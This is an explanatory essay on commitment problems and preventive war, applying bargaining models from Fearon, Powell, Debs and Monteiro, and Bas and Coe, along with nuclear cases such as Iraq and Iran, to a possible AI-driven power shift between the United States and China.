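# Commitment problems when advanced AI shifts power between states

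## Why an expected shift in power can make a promise worthless

In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two sides prefer an agreement to conflict, but the agreement fails because both know that one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. The usual cause is a power shift, a change in how well each side would do in an open conflict and therefore in what each can demand without one. A power shift involves a rising state, which expects to gain, and a declining state, which expects to lose. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept later, so it may act now to stop its rival from becoming stronger. Such preventive action ranges from trade restrictions to war.

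Writers on AI use this idea because advanced AI, which matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, might shift power between states very quickly, especially between the United States and China. At the extreme, some expect it to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) say it is far from clear that such a lead is possible, but that foreign governments may act on the fear of it anyway.

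With AI, the rising state may be the one already ahead, rather than a latecomer overtaking a leader as in the familiar historical pattern. The United States has several advantages in AI development, and Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. One reason is that AI systems can help build their successors. For bargaining purposes, China could therefore be the declining state without ever having led.

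### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

The modern argument starts with the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that war is costly. Whatever division of territory or influence a war ends in, the two states could have agreed on it at the start and saved the lives and the money.

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. They can instead fight, at a cost of $20 each, for an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and neither will accept less. But every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight would. These splits make up the bargaining range. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and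 cB, the range for A's share runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

The costs of war count relative to the value of what is at stake, so the same destruction weighs less with a government that believes its country's survival is in question. This matters a good deal in discussions of decisive strategic advantage. The result also depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers undemanding: there is a true probability of victory, leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states, and the states can divide what they dispute, using side payments if necessary.

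If a bargaining range nearly always exists, a complete explanation of war has to show why the two sides did not settle. Several common explanations are true but leave this out: no world government stops states from attacking, attackers often expect to gain more than they lose, and states fear stronger rivals. Fearon finds two main reasons why states fail to settle.

One is an information problem, in which the sides know different things about power or resolve and have reason to mislead each other. Suppose the seller of a used car would take $4,000 and the buyer would pay $5,000. Each gains by pretending to care less about the sale than he does, so sometimes the buyer walks away from a deal that both wanted. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their forces were almost certain to win. Japan's chief of staff, who had far better intelligence about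 both armies, put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

The other answer is the commitment problem. Suppose an employer could send a worker on an expensive course, and both would gain if she then stayed on at a modest wage. The course would make her worth more to other firms, so she could demand a higher wage once she finished it. The employer foresees this and does not pay for the course. Neither has hidden anything, and the worker may sincerely mean to stay. An employer and a worker can solve this problem with a contract because a court will enforce it, but no court can enforce a contract between great powers.

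An information problem eases as the sides learn more about each other, while a commitment problem can get worse. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became less willing to settle. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating a Hitler who wanted land in the East. Powell grants that uncertainty also played a part, because Hitler didn't know whether Britain would fight and this affected when the war came. But Hitler attacked Britain in 1940 when he had every reason to know that it was standing firm.

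### How large a shift an agreement can survive

A slightly rearranged version of Fearon's simple model of preventive war gives a limit on how fast power can shift before agreement fails.

In every period, two states divide whatever they dispute, which is worth one unit in total. Both value a unit next period at d today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A payoff of x in every period, starting now, is therefore worth x/(1 − d). The declining state would win a war with probability p if it fought now, and with probability p − s if it fought in the next period or later. The winner takes the whole unit in every period from then on, but war lowers the declining state's payoff by c per period. Fighting now is therefore worth (p − c)/(1 − d) to the declining state.

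Consider what it can expect if it waits. After the shift the rising state can hold it to its war payoff, p − s − c per period, because at that price the declining state has nothing to gain by fighting. The rising state may promise more today. When the time comes it will have no reason to pay, and no one will make it pay. The best it can credibly offer is the whole unit now, followed by p − s − c in every later period. Peace requires that this be worth at least as much as war:

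1 + d(p − s − c)/(1 − d) ≥ (p − c)/(1 − d)

Multiplying through by 1 − d and collecting terms gives

s ≤ (1 − d)(1 + c − p)/d

The inequality means that peace survives if a single payment today can cover the declining state's recurring loss. Today the rising state can pay the declining state at most 1 + c − p more than war would yield. The loss of s recurs in every period from the next one on and is worth ds/(1 − d) today. Fearon states the same condition with a cost of war that the state incurs once instead of in every period.

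If p = 0.7, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the limit on s is 0.1 × 0.4/0.9, or about 0.044. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning instead falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in one period. War today is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6 to it, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.8 from the next period on. To match war, the rising state would have to hand over 4.2 today. The declining state fights because that is 4.2 times all there is to divide today, so the rising state cannot offer it.

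If the same fall in power happens in ten steps of 0.04 instead of all at once, peace holds. In the first period the declining state needs a share of 0.96, which is nearly everything but still possible. The share it needs then drops by 0.04 each period, to 0.60 just before the last step, and settles at 0.2 once the shift is over. At each step, there is still enough to compensate the declining state for its next loss of power.

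| Fall in the declining state's chance of winning | d | Limit on s at the start | Share it needs today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.3 in one period | 0.9 | 0.044 | 4.2 | Conflict |
| 0.7 to 0.3 in ten steps of 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.96 | Peace |
| 0.7 to 0.3 in ten steps of 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 4.56 | Conflict |

The last row shows the effect of patience. With d = 0.99 the limit drops to about 0.004 and even the slow fall leads to conflict. This is the opposite of what many people expect, since patience usually helps cooperation. Here a patient state gives great weight to the long run of poor terms after the shift, and one period's generosity cannot make up for it. (The comparison holds the length of a period fixed. Cutting each period into shorter ones would also bring d closer to 1, but it would shrink the shift per period along with it.)

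How strict the limit is depends on which state makes the offers. In the version above, the rising state makes them and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps those savings even after it has weakened. Very patient states then fight over a single shift only if it is larger than roughly the share of all value that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth, the threshold is about 0.11. A sudden fall of 0.4 leads to war in both versions. A single fall of 0.04 does not in Powell's, though slow falls that persist for long enough can still lead to war. The small numbers in the table should therefore not be read as forecasts, but the speed and size of the shift matter whichever state makes the offers.

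The declining state need not be certain that the shift will come. If p will either fall by 0.4 or stay the same, the state's expected loss exceeds the limit of 0.044 once the chance of the fall is above one in nine. The declining state need not be the stronger side either. A state with p = 0.4 that expects to fall to 0.1 would need three times the whole unit today. A weaker state can tolerate a somewhat larger shift because it expects less from war to begin with, and the limit on s for this state is about 0.078.

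The cost of war can deter the declining state from attacking, and between nuclear powers it could be enormous. Suppose the shift would leave the declining state with nothing. Peace then offers it at most one unit today and zero afterwards, so it holds back only if p − c is no larger than 1 − d. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.9, war must cost at least 0.6 per period, or six-tenths of everything in dispute, to deter it. A nuclear exchange might well cost more than that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, and doubt that an attack could eliminate the rival's AI programme anyway. They still think that either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, rather than let the other gain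 a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Sabotage and trade restrictions cost far less than war, so they become tempting sooner, though they may also do less to stop the shift.

Fearon argues that a declining state may fight now because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. It need not distrust its rival's character either. Both sides may understand each other perfectly, because the shift in power itself gives the rising state an incentive to break the deal. The declining state also cannot credibly commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, since once power has shifted it will prefer those terms to a war. If it could make that commitment, the rising state could not force worse terms on it, and there would be no reason to fight now.

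Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to do so, and Austria would have had to give way, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon does not claim that this problem caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear, combined with other causes such as hidden information, made them more willing to risk war. Similarly, an expected shift in power from AI could make a crisis over something else more dangerous without being enough to start a war.

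### One mechanism behind several kinds of war

A label that covers every broken promise would explain little. Powell therefore asked whether the different commitment problems in the literature have anything in common beyond the absence of an enforcer, and found that they do. In his general set-up two actors divide a flow of benefits, and each can use force to lock in an expected share of it, at the price of destroying some of the flow. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining actor can lock in, and B the value of the whole flow. Agreement must fail if

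d·M₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is the growth in what the rising actor can take by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two could secure by fighting today. In the worked example with d = 0.9, the surplus is 2 if war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period. The sudden shift of 3.4 exceeds that surplus, but the first slow step is only 0.16.

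Preventive war fits the condition directly. Powell argues that preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because striking first brings an advantage, fits it too, because the decision to hold back is itself a power shift. A state that bargains today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow, and if that chance is worth more than the surplus, the state attacks. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than meet in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose each of two states would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.35 if the other did, and that war costs each of them 0.1. Each then needs a share of at least 0.55 to leave the other alone, and no division gives both that much. The pure case may be rare in real wars. Fearon could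 not find leaders who reasoned this way even in July 1914, and he thinks first-strike advantages mostly do harm by narrowing the range of workable deals.

States also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, so a concession can shift the balance between them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns might have given up the islands to avoid a war, but they feared that he would use the improved position to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In later work Fearon showed that a series of concessions need not end in war if each one changes the military balance only slightly, because the stronger side can then take what it wants in steps too small to make the other side fight. War can result when a single concession, such as a mountain pass or river line, changes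 the odds sharply. Powell found that, depending on which side makes the offers, this jump may have to be about as large as the loss from war to cause one. Taiwan could become such a case because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

Powell also treats wars over something indivisible, such as a throne, as a commitment problem, whereas Fearon had kept them separate. Two states could always draw lots for the throne, with the same odds that a war would give them and none of the destruction. Parties to a lawsuit make a similar choice when they agree to binding arbitration instead of a trial. But states have no way to make the draw binding, so the loser can still go to war.

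He does identify one cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may prefer fighting one war to paying indefinitely for the arms needed to deter a rival. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that maintaining a sufficient deterrent against the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A long, expensive AI race could similarly tempt a state to go to war, even if neither side ever pulled ahead.

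### How does fighting end the problem?

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that the usual theory of how commitment problems cause war doesn't explain how those wars end. If two states can make peace while the commitment problem persists, they could have made peace before the war, and the problem cannot have caused it. So if a commitment problem does start a war, something must remove it by the time the war ends. Total victory would remove it, because the destroyed state's promises no longer matter, but in the paper's count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended with both sides still able to fight.

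Their own answer is that destruction shrinks what is at stake. They model war as a series of battles in which a surprise attack brings a large advantage. While both sides are rich, a surprise attack during peace talks is worth the risk. Each battle destroys resources and so reduces the gain from surprise, until the threat of renewed war is enough to protect a settlement. In their numerical example, the two sides begin with 72 in total, including a disputed prize worth 12. They settle in the thirteenth period, with 48 left. The war has destroyed twice the value of the prize, and each side would have been better off conceding it at the outset. The two sides could have settled from the sixth period on if each could have credibly threatened to fight to exhaustion, but both knew they would take the next good chance of peace.

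Fearon (2007) partly concedes the objection in a draft, *Fighting rather than Bargaining*. He writes that a pure commitment story fits negotiated endings poorly, because such a war should end only when one side is defeated or when something from outside, such as a third party stepping in, makes an agreement enforceable. He is also dissatisfied with the shrinking-prize model, which he thinks makes strong assumptions about how war works and cannot cover cases where the combatants seem to have learned something by fighting. Powell (2012) offers a simpler reply in *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*. One function of fighting is to forestall an adverse shift in power. If it succeeds, the reason for fighting goes away and a settlement can hold.

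That last reply seems the most useful one for AI, because it offers a way to judge preventive action short of war. Sabotage or a trade restriction removes the commitment problem if it ends a rival's prospect of pulling ahead, but if it delays the rival by a year, both states face the same problem a year later, perhaps with less goodwill. The shrinking-prize model is harder to apply to AI, since it is hard to see how a dispute over export licences or a cyberattack on a data centre would destroy enough of the stake to matter.

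### Stopping the shift, sharing its gains or binding the winner

In this model, the declining state chooses between fighting now and relying on a future share that no one guarantees. States might therefore avoid war by stopping or slowing the shift in power, sharing the gains from it, or binding the rising state to its promises.

Stopping the shift means keeping s under the limit. Fearon notes that the rising state can itself have an incentive to limit the sources of its new strength, or to transfer some of them away, since doing so may avoid an attack. An agreement to do this depends on verification, because the declining state has to be able to check that the limits hold. The model takes the shift as given, but in practice it often results from a state's choice to invest, which a rival may be able to deter or bargain over.

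Sharing has a precedent in the old European balance of power, where diplomats called it compensation. A state that gained territory was expected to let the others make matching gains, and sometimes did, which reduced their reason to attack it. The effect of sharing depends largely on what the states share. Territory strengthens the state that holds it, and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) may do the same if it is on the recipient's own soil. But a rising state that agrees to pay out part of its AI profits can stop paying once it is strong enough, which leaves the declining state relying on a promise again.

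Binding the winner means accepting that the shift will happen and trying to make the promise hold afterwards. Patell and Guest define restraint in this sense. Their definition covers a United States that could threaten its rivals' survival and has arranged not to, but excludes policies that avoid the advantage in the first place. The worked example shows roughly how strong the arrangement must be. When the declining state's chance of winning drops at once from 0.7 to 0.3, it will keep the peace if it receives the whole unit today and can count on about 0.56 in every later period. The rising state could hold it to 0.2, so breaking the promise is worth about 0.36 per period, or some 3.6 times everything the two states divide in a period. The rising state might tie its hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if and only if it breaks its word, or it might give a hostage, something of value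 that the other side or a third party can seize or destroy if it does. Whatever it stakes must be worth more than it would gain by breaking the promise, and must stay out of its reach after it has become much stronger.

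## Nuclear weapons programmes: when the shift in power is itself a choice

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given. Economic growth can shift power without any state choosing it, but it usually does so slowly. In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher gives the example of Japan and Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s. Both chose not to build powerful armed forces or nuclear weapons, and the United States never regarded them as a security threat. Iran's economy, if anything, has declined relative to America's, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would make Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time.

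A shift of the second sort is endogenous, meaning it results from a state's own choice to invest. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that choice to the theory. They found that if a rival can see the investment perfectly, peace always holds, however large the shift would have been.

### Why a visible programme need not lead to war

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a shorter account of their theory, Debs and Monteiro (2013) describe a nuclear programme as a costly investment with delayed returns. A state first decides whether to pay for the programme. The weapons take years to arrive, and in the meantime its rival, which is still stronger, sees some evidence of what the state is doing and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack and the programme succeeds, power shifts and the two sides settle on new terms.

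The rival compares the harm a war would do it now with the loss it would suffer under those new terms. If war would hurt it less, it will attack any programme it can see. The other state can foresee that it would pay for a programme, be attacked and end up with no weapons, so it does not start one and there is no war. If war would hurt the rival more than the shift would, the programme goes ahead and the rival accepts it rather than fight.

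An example with invented numbers shows what happens when the rival is less able to see a programme. Suppose a successful programme would transfer 40 units of value, in total from now on, from the rival to the state that arms. The programme uses up 10 units. An attack leaves the attacker 15 units worse off and its target 30 units worse off, and always ends the programme if there is one. A rival that sees a programme attacks it, because it would lose 15 units by attacking and 40 if the programme succeeded. A state that expects its programme to be seen therefore does not build one.

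Now suppose the rival cannot see whether the other state is arming. If it expected the other state to arm, it would attack, making arming pointless, but if it expected the other state not to arm, it would hold back, making arming worthwhile. The only stable outcome is for each side to act unpredictably. The rival is indifferent about attacking when the chance of a programme is 15/40, or 37.5%. The other state is indifferent about arming when the chance of an attack is 75%, because a one-in-four chance of gaining 40 is worth just the 10 that arming costs. War is therefore likely, and most wars are against a state that is not arming.

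| Chance that the rival detects a programme | Chance that the state arms | Chance of attack without evidence | Chance of war against a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.5% | 75% | 47% |
| 20% | 43% | 62% | 35% |
| More than 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Peace in this example does not require perfect information. If the chance of detection is above 43%, arming is not worth the risk even if the rival attacks only on evidence, so the rival has no need to attack on suspicion. Below 43%, a small increase in the chance of detection makes the state slightly more willing to arm, because its rival is somewhat reassured when it finds no evidence.

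Debs and Monteiro still regard this as a commitment problem, since the state cannot credibly promise not to arm in secret. But in their account it leads to war only when combined with an information problem, whereas in Fearon's the two sides could fight even with complete information.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. American leaders suspected that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, which would have protected him from outside attempts to remove him. The Gulf War of 1991 suggested that the United States could defeat a non-nuclear Iraq with fairly small losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration trusted its intelligence agencies less to spot a threat in time, and it worried that Iraq might pass a weapon to terrorists. Under the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President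 Dick Cheney, the United States was to treat unlikely but very damaging events as if they were certain. In the terms of the example, a 1% chance justifies an attack only if the losses from the shift would be more than a hundred times those from the war.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their findings were ambiguous, and it became clear only after the invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Debs and Monteiro call this a mistaken war because it targeted a state that was not arming, though the decision to attack may have been rational given the evidence. They also explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which had a nuclear programme. North Korea could do terrible damage with its conventional weapons, so a war there would have been far more destructive. And because the United States had few options against North Korea anyway, a North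 Korean bomb would have changed less.

The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, agreed with much of this but asked where the uncertainty was. He wrote that everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Farley (2016) provides some evidence against him in *Uncertainty Kills*, which reproduces a passage from a Joint Chiefs of Staff report that put American knowledge of various aspects of the Iraqi programme at between 0% and about 75%. The military's own analysts therefore knew that their knowledge was limited, though that doesn't show that the people who chose war gave those limits any weight. Better inspections might have prevented the war if leaders were unsure, but if they were sure and wrong, inspections would have helped only if leaders had been willing to believe the findings.

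Lake also objected that a two-player model leaves out Iran and possible rebels at home, whom Saddam was partly trying to deter by keeping his weapons programmes ambiguous. He added that the administration barely considered the cost of governing Iraq afterwards, so its comparison of costs was badly wrong from the start. Debs and Monteiro replied to the first objection that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade before the invasion, so his doing so could not be what led to war in 2003.

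William Spaniel argued that imperfect information could not explain the war at all. By mid-February 2003 there were 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, and Saddam could no longer think that the United States was bluffing. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, later recalled that Iraqi officials became almost frantic in trying to cooperate. If the Bush administration had attacked because it lacked information, it should have paused then, but it did not. Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports at the time were much more ambiguous than his memoir. They added that even proof that Iraq had no programme in March 2003 might not have been enough to avert war, because the United States doubted that it would detect a later one. This fits their theory, but it also means that very little Iraq could have shown the inspectors would be evidence against that theory.

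All of this assumes that Iraqi weapons were the real reason for the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides the scholarship into a security school, which accepts that they were, and a hegemony school, which holds that the United States fought to preserve and extend its dominance. Butt (2019), in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues that the attacks of 2001 had challenged American authority and that the United States invaded to reassert it. If so, Iraq is hardly a case of preventive war, and even perfect information about its weapons might not have prevented the invasion. This dispute makes Iraq weak evidence for the theory, even though it illustrates the theory well.

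### Waiting until the programme is close

A rival often knows that a weapons programme exists but is unsure how far it has progressed. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) starts with the puzzle of why the United States let the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. He knew that the Soviets were working on a bomb, but he did nothing to stop them before they tested one in 1949.

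In their model, the rival's programme has some chance λ of succeeding in each period. With the symbols of the previous section, and a cost of war of c to each side, the declining state attacks if

dλ(s − 2c)/(1 − d) > 1 + c − p

The left side is the expected loss from the shift, less what the two sides would save by staying at peace afterwards. The right side is the most that the rival can offer today beyond what war would yield. Take the earlier sudden shift, with p = 0.7, s = 0.4, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9. The declining state attacks if λ is above about 22%. (The corresponding figure in the previous section was one in nine. It is higher here because the declining state keeps the savings from peace once its rival has armed, and so has less to fear from waiting.)

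A programme's chance of success usually grows as work proceeds. Early on, the declining state would rather put off the costs of war, so it watches and waits until success seems near. But its rival may get lucky and finish early. Bas and Coe think this happened in 1949, because American leaders expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer. They say there is only some evidence for this, and other historians stress that the United States was unprepared for another war or had moral objections to starting one.

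Waiting also gives the rival a reason to hide its progress, even if everyone knows about the programme. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe work out what a watching state should then believe. Suppose a programme has to pass two stages. In each period it has a 40% chance of completing the first and, once it has done so, a 30% chance of completing the second and producing a bomb. Even if the watching state gets no news about which stage the programme has reached, it should grow more suspicious as time passes. By their formula, it should put the chance that the programme has entered the second stage at 32% after one period, 76% after five and 91% after ten.

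If a 30% chance of success is high enough to justify attacking a programme known to be in its second stage, the watching state may eventually attack based only on its estimate of the probability that the programme has reached that stage. Such a war can also be mistaken, but unlike in Iraq, the programme exists and is less advanced than the attacker believes. Inspectors who could show that it was still in its first stage would bring the estimate back to zero and end the crisis. The estimate doesn't always rise to near certainty, however. If the second stage is easier than the first, with a 50% chance of success compared with 30%, the estimate never passes 43%, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a bomb by now.

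The historical record gives the model some support. According to the Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the 2016 paper, states launched preventive attacks in about 6% of peacetime cases in which estimates put a bomb less than four years away, compared with 1.9% of other peacetime cases. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a bomb seemed near. Estimates of progress matter, but even states that believed a bomb was near usually did not attack.

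The same estimates affect when states can make deals. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that agreements to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. Sanctions may be enough to enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate attack enforces a late one. The late deal must be more generous, because the state has more to give up. A state that expects this may refuse an early deal and keep working to get better terms.

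### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2013 Debs and Monteiro argued against attacking Iran because some of its main nuclear sites were near cities or deep underground, and a limited strike would probably not end the programme and might speed it up. They also thought American and Israeli nuclear weapons would limit what Iran could gain from a bomb. A critic in the Washington Monthly asked how striking a few facilities could be too costly if invading Iraq and occupying it for years had not been.

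Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had reported in May that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. An attack had also become less dangerous, because Israel had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and greatly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. In Bas and Coe's model, an attack is more likely when the target is closer to having a bomb and when war would do the attacker less harm.

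Iran's case fits less well with the claim that a visible investment will be deterred. Inspectors had reported that Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021, and the danger of an attack did not stop it. Perhaps the threat deterred only the final step. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, while Israel's government said in June that it was moving towards one. Iran may also have benefited from stopping short. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a state can gain political leverage from an unfinished programme through the prospect that it will build a bomb, its ability to retaliate after a delay, or doubt about whether it already has one. The chapter also warns that this route to security is full of obstacles, and Iran's experience is consistent with that warning.

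The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The strikes therefore left Iran's rivals knowing less about what remained of the programme, which on Debs and Monteiro's theory makes another attack more likely. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The timing is consistent with the idea that a limited strike only postpones the problem, but does not prove it, because the nuclear programme was not their only dispute with Iran.

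### Investing in AI

Kocher found the theory reassuring when he applied it to China. China had already acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, and the other large shift he could imagine, a navy able to operate worldwide, would take decades to build, and other states would be able to see it happening. A shift in power from advanced AI could be faster and harder to observe.

A large data centre needs land, a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, so neither the United States nor China could easily hide its whole AI effort from the other. Better algorithms and the results of a training run leave no such trace. Each government therefore knows that the other is investing but not how close it is to a decisive result, which makes Bas and Coe's model a better guide than Debs and Monteiro's. Progress is also harder to estimate than it was for the bomb. The United States knew the steps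 to a nuclear weapon because it had taken them, but no one has yet built AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage, so even the company closest to it may not know how much work is left.

Bas and Coe consider the period before either side has a new technology. They show that war can begin even then if one side is much more likely to get the technology first, or if both expect that whoever gets it first will fight to stop the other from catching up. Their example is the Six-Day War of 1967, in which they think fear of Israel's nuclear programme played a part, though historians dispute this. They also argue that uncertainty about what the next technology will do makes such a war less likely. This is mildly reassuring about AI, at least while governments disagree about how much it will change the balance of power.

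The delay between investing and gaining power gives a rival a chance to act. Nuclear programmes have usually taken many years. A data centre may take a year or two to build, but a better algorithm can run on chips that are already installed, perhaps within days. Some delay would remain, because an army would still need time to turn a more capable AI system into better weapons and plans. But the stage of investment that outsiders can most easily see may end well before the stage that matters most.

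AI also has far more civilian value than a nuclear weapons programme. In the earlier example, suppose that the investment brings 25 units of economic benefit as well as the 40 from the shift in power, and that an attack would destroy both. The chance of detection needed to deter the investment rises from 43% to about 58%. A rival that detects the investment also learns less about its purpose, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army. A government that gives up AI to reassure a rival would also give up economic growth, and a rival that forces it to do so may create a different danger. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, show that a weaker state may go to war because a stronger one is holding back its growth, even if the weaker state is rising. In their model, this happens when the lost output exceeds the cost of war to both sides. They use the theory to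 explain why Germany and Japan went to war against stronger powers in the Second World War.

Most of the money for American AI comes from private companies, which invest for profit. A foreign threat would deter them only if it led Washington to restrain them, and Washington may learn about an advance after the company does. Officials in Beijing might reasonably doubt that an American president could promise a slower pace on behalf of several competing firms. For governments, part of the shift therefore looks more like Fearon's original case, in which power changes without any state choosing it. Governments still have some control over the shift, because they can tax, license or subsidise AI companies.

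AI improves gradually and unevenly, without a clear threshold like a nuclear test. Suppose that the loss of 40 units comes in eight steps of 5. If a rival would lose 15 units by attacking, it never attacks when it looks only at the next step. A rival that looks further ahead may still attack, but it has no obvious moment to do so or to say that the other side has gone too far. The steps may also be unequal, and much of the shift could come at once if AI begins to improve itself quickly. The nuclear threshold was never perfectly sharp either. Iran's rivals, for example, disagreed about which activities counted as building a weapon.

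The largest difference is that China, like the United States, already has nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result depends on a credible threat to attack, and a threat of nuclear war over a data centre is not very credible. If a rival would lose more than the 40 units at stake by attacking, it tolerates the programme, as the United States tolerated North Korea's. Open investment can then continue without being deterred or leading to war. This could change if a government expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it may then put the loss far above 40. The government may also turn to less drastic measures, such as sabotage. If sabotage would set it back 2 units and prevent the whole loss of 40, it is worthwhile when the chance of the shift is above 5%. If it would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the chance must be above 20%. With AI, mistaken preventive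 action short of war therefore seems more likely than a mistaken preventive war, although the rival might retaliate and the conflict could escalate to war.

Several lessons from the nuclear cases still apply to AI. Governments will probably act on estimates of how close a rival is, and those estimates can grow more alarming without new evidence. Better monitoring will not always help. Bas and Coe found that it can encourage a state to arm, partly because a rival reassured by early reports may relax too soon and give the programme time to succeed. The lesson about early deals also seems to apply, since a government that expects more generous terms once its AI is nearly decisive has a reason to refuse limits now. But Bas and Coe also found that states can make a deal only if they would otherwise face a damaging conflict. The threat of attack is weak between two nuclear powers, so an agreement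 on AI would need some other penalty to enforce it.

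## "Superintelligence Strategy" and James Fearon's reply: could an AI lead be decisive?

A nuclear power would risk attacking another only if it expected an enormous loss otherwise. The danger of an AI race between the United States and China therefore depends partly on how much power the winner could gain.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an extreme answer in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). In passages that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he wrote that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began improving itself rapidly, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He argued that better sensors would improve missile defence and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, so the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed country.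 He wanted the United States to race ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build advanced AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose such a programme but largely share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

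### From a small lead to a large one

"Superintelligence Strategy" starts with AI systems that do AI research on their own. Suppose one works at 100 times human speed and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this makes overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that began one year behind would reach the leader's starting point just as the leader completed ten years' worth of progress. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process may already be visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

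The lead would matter less if the rival could steal the models behind it. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might never fall far behind if it could keep copying American models. But with fewer chips, China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has, since each chip can do work that once needed people.

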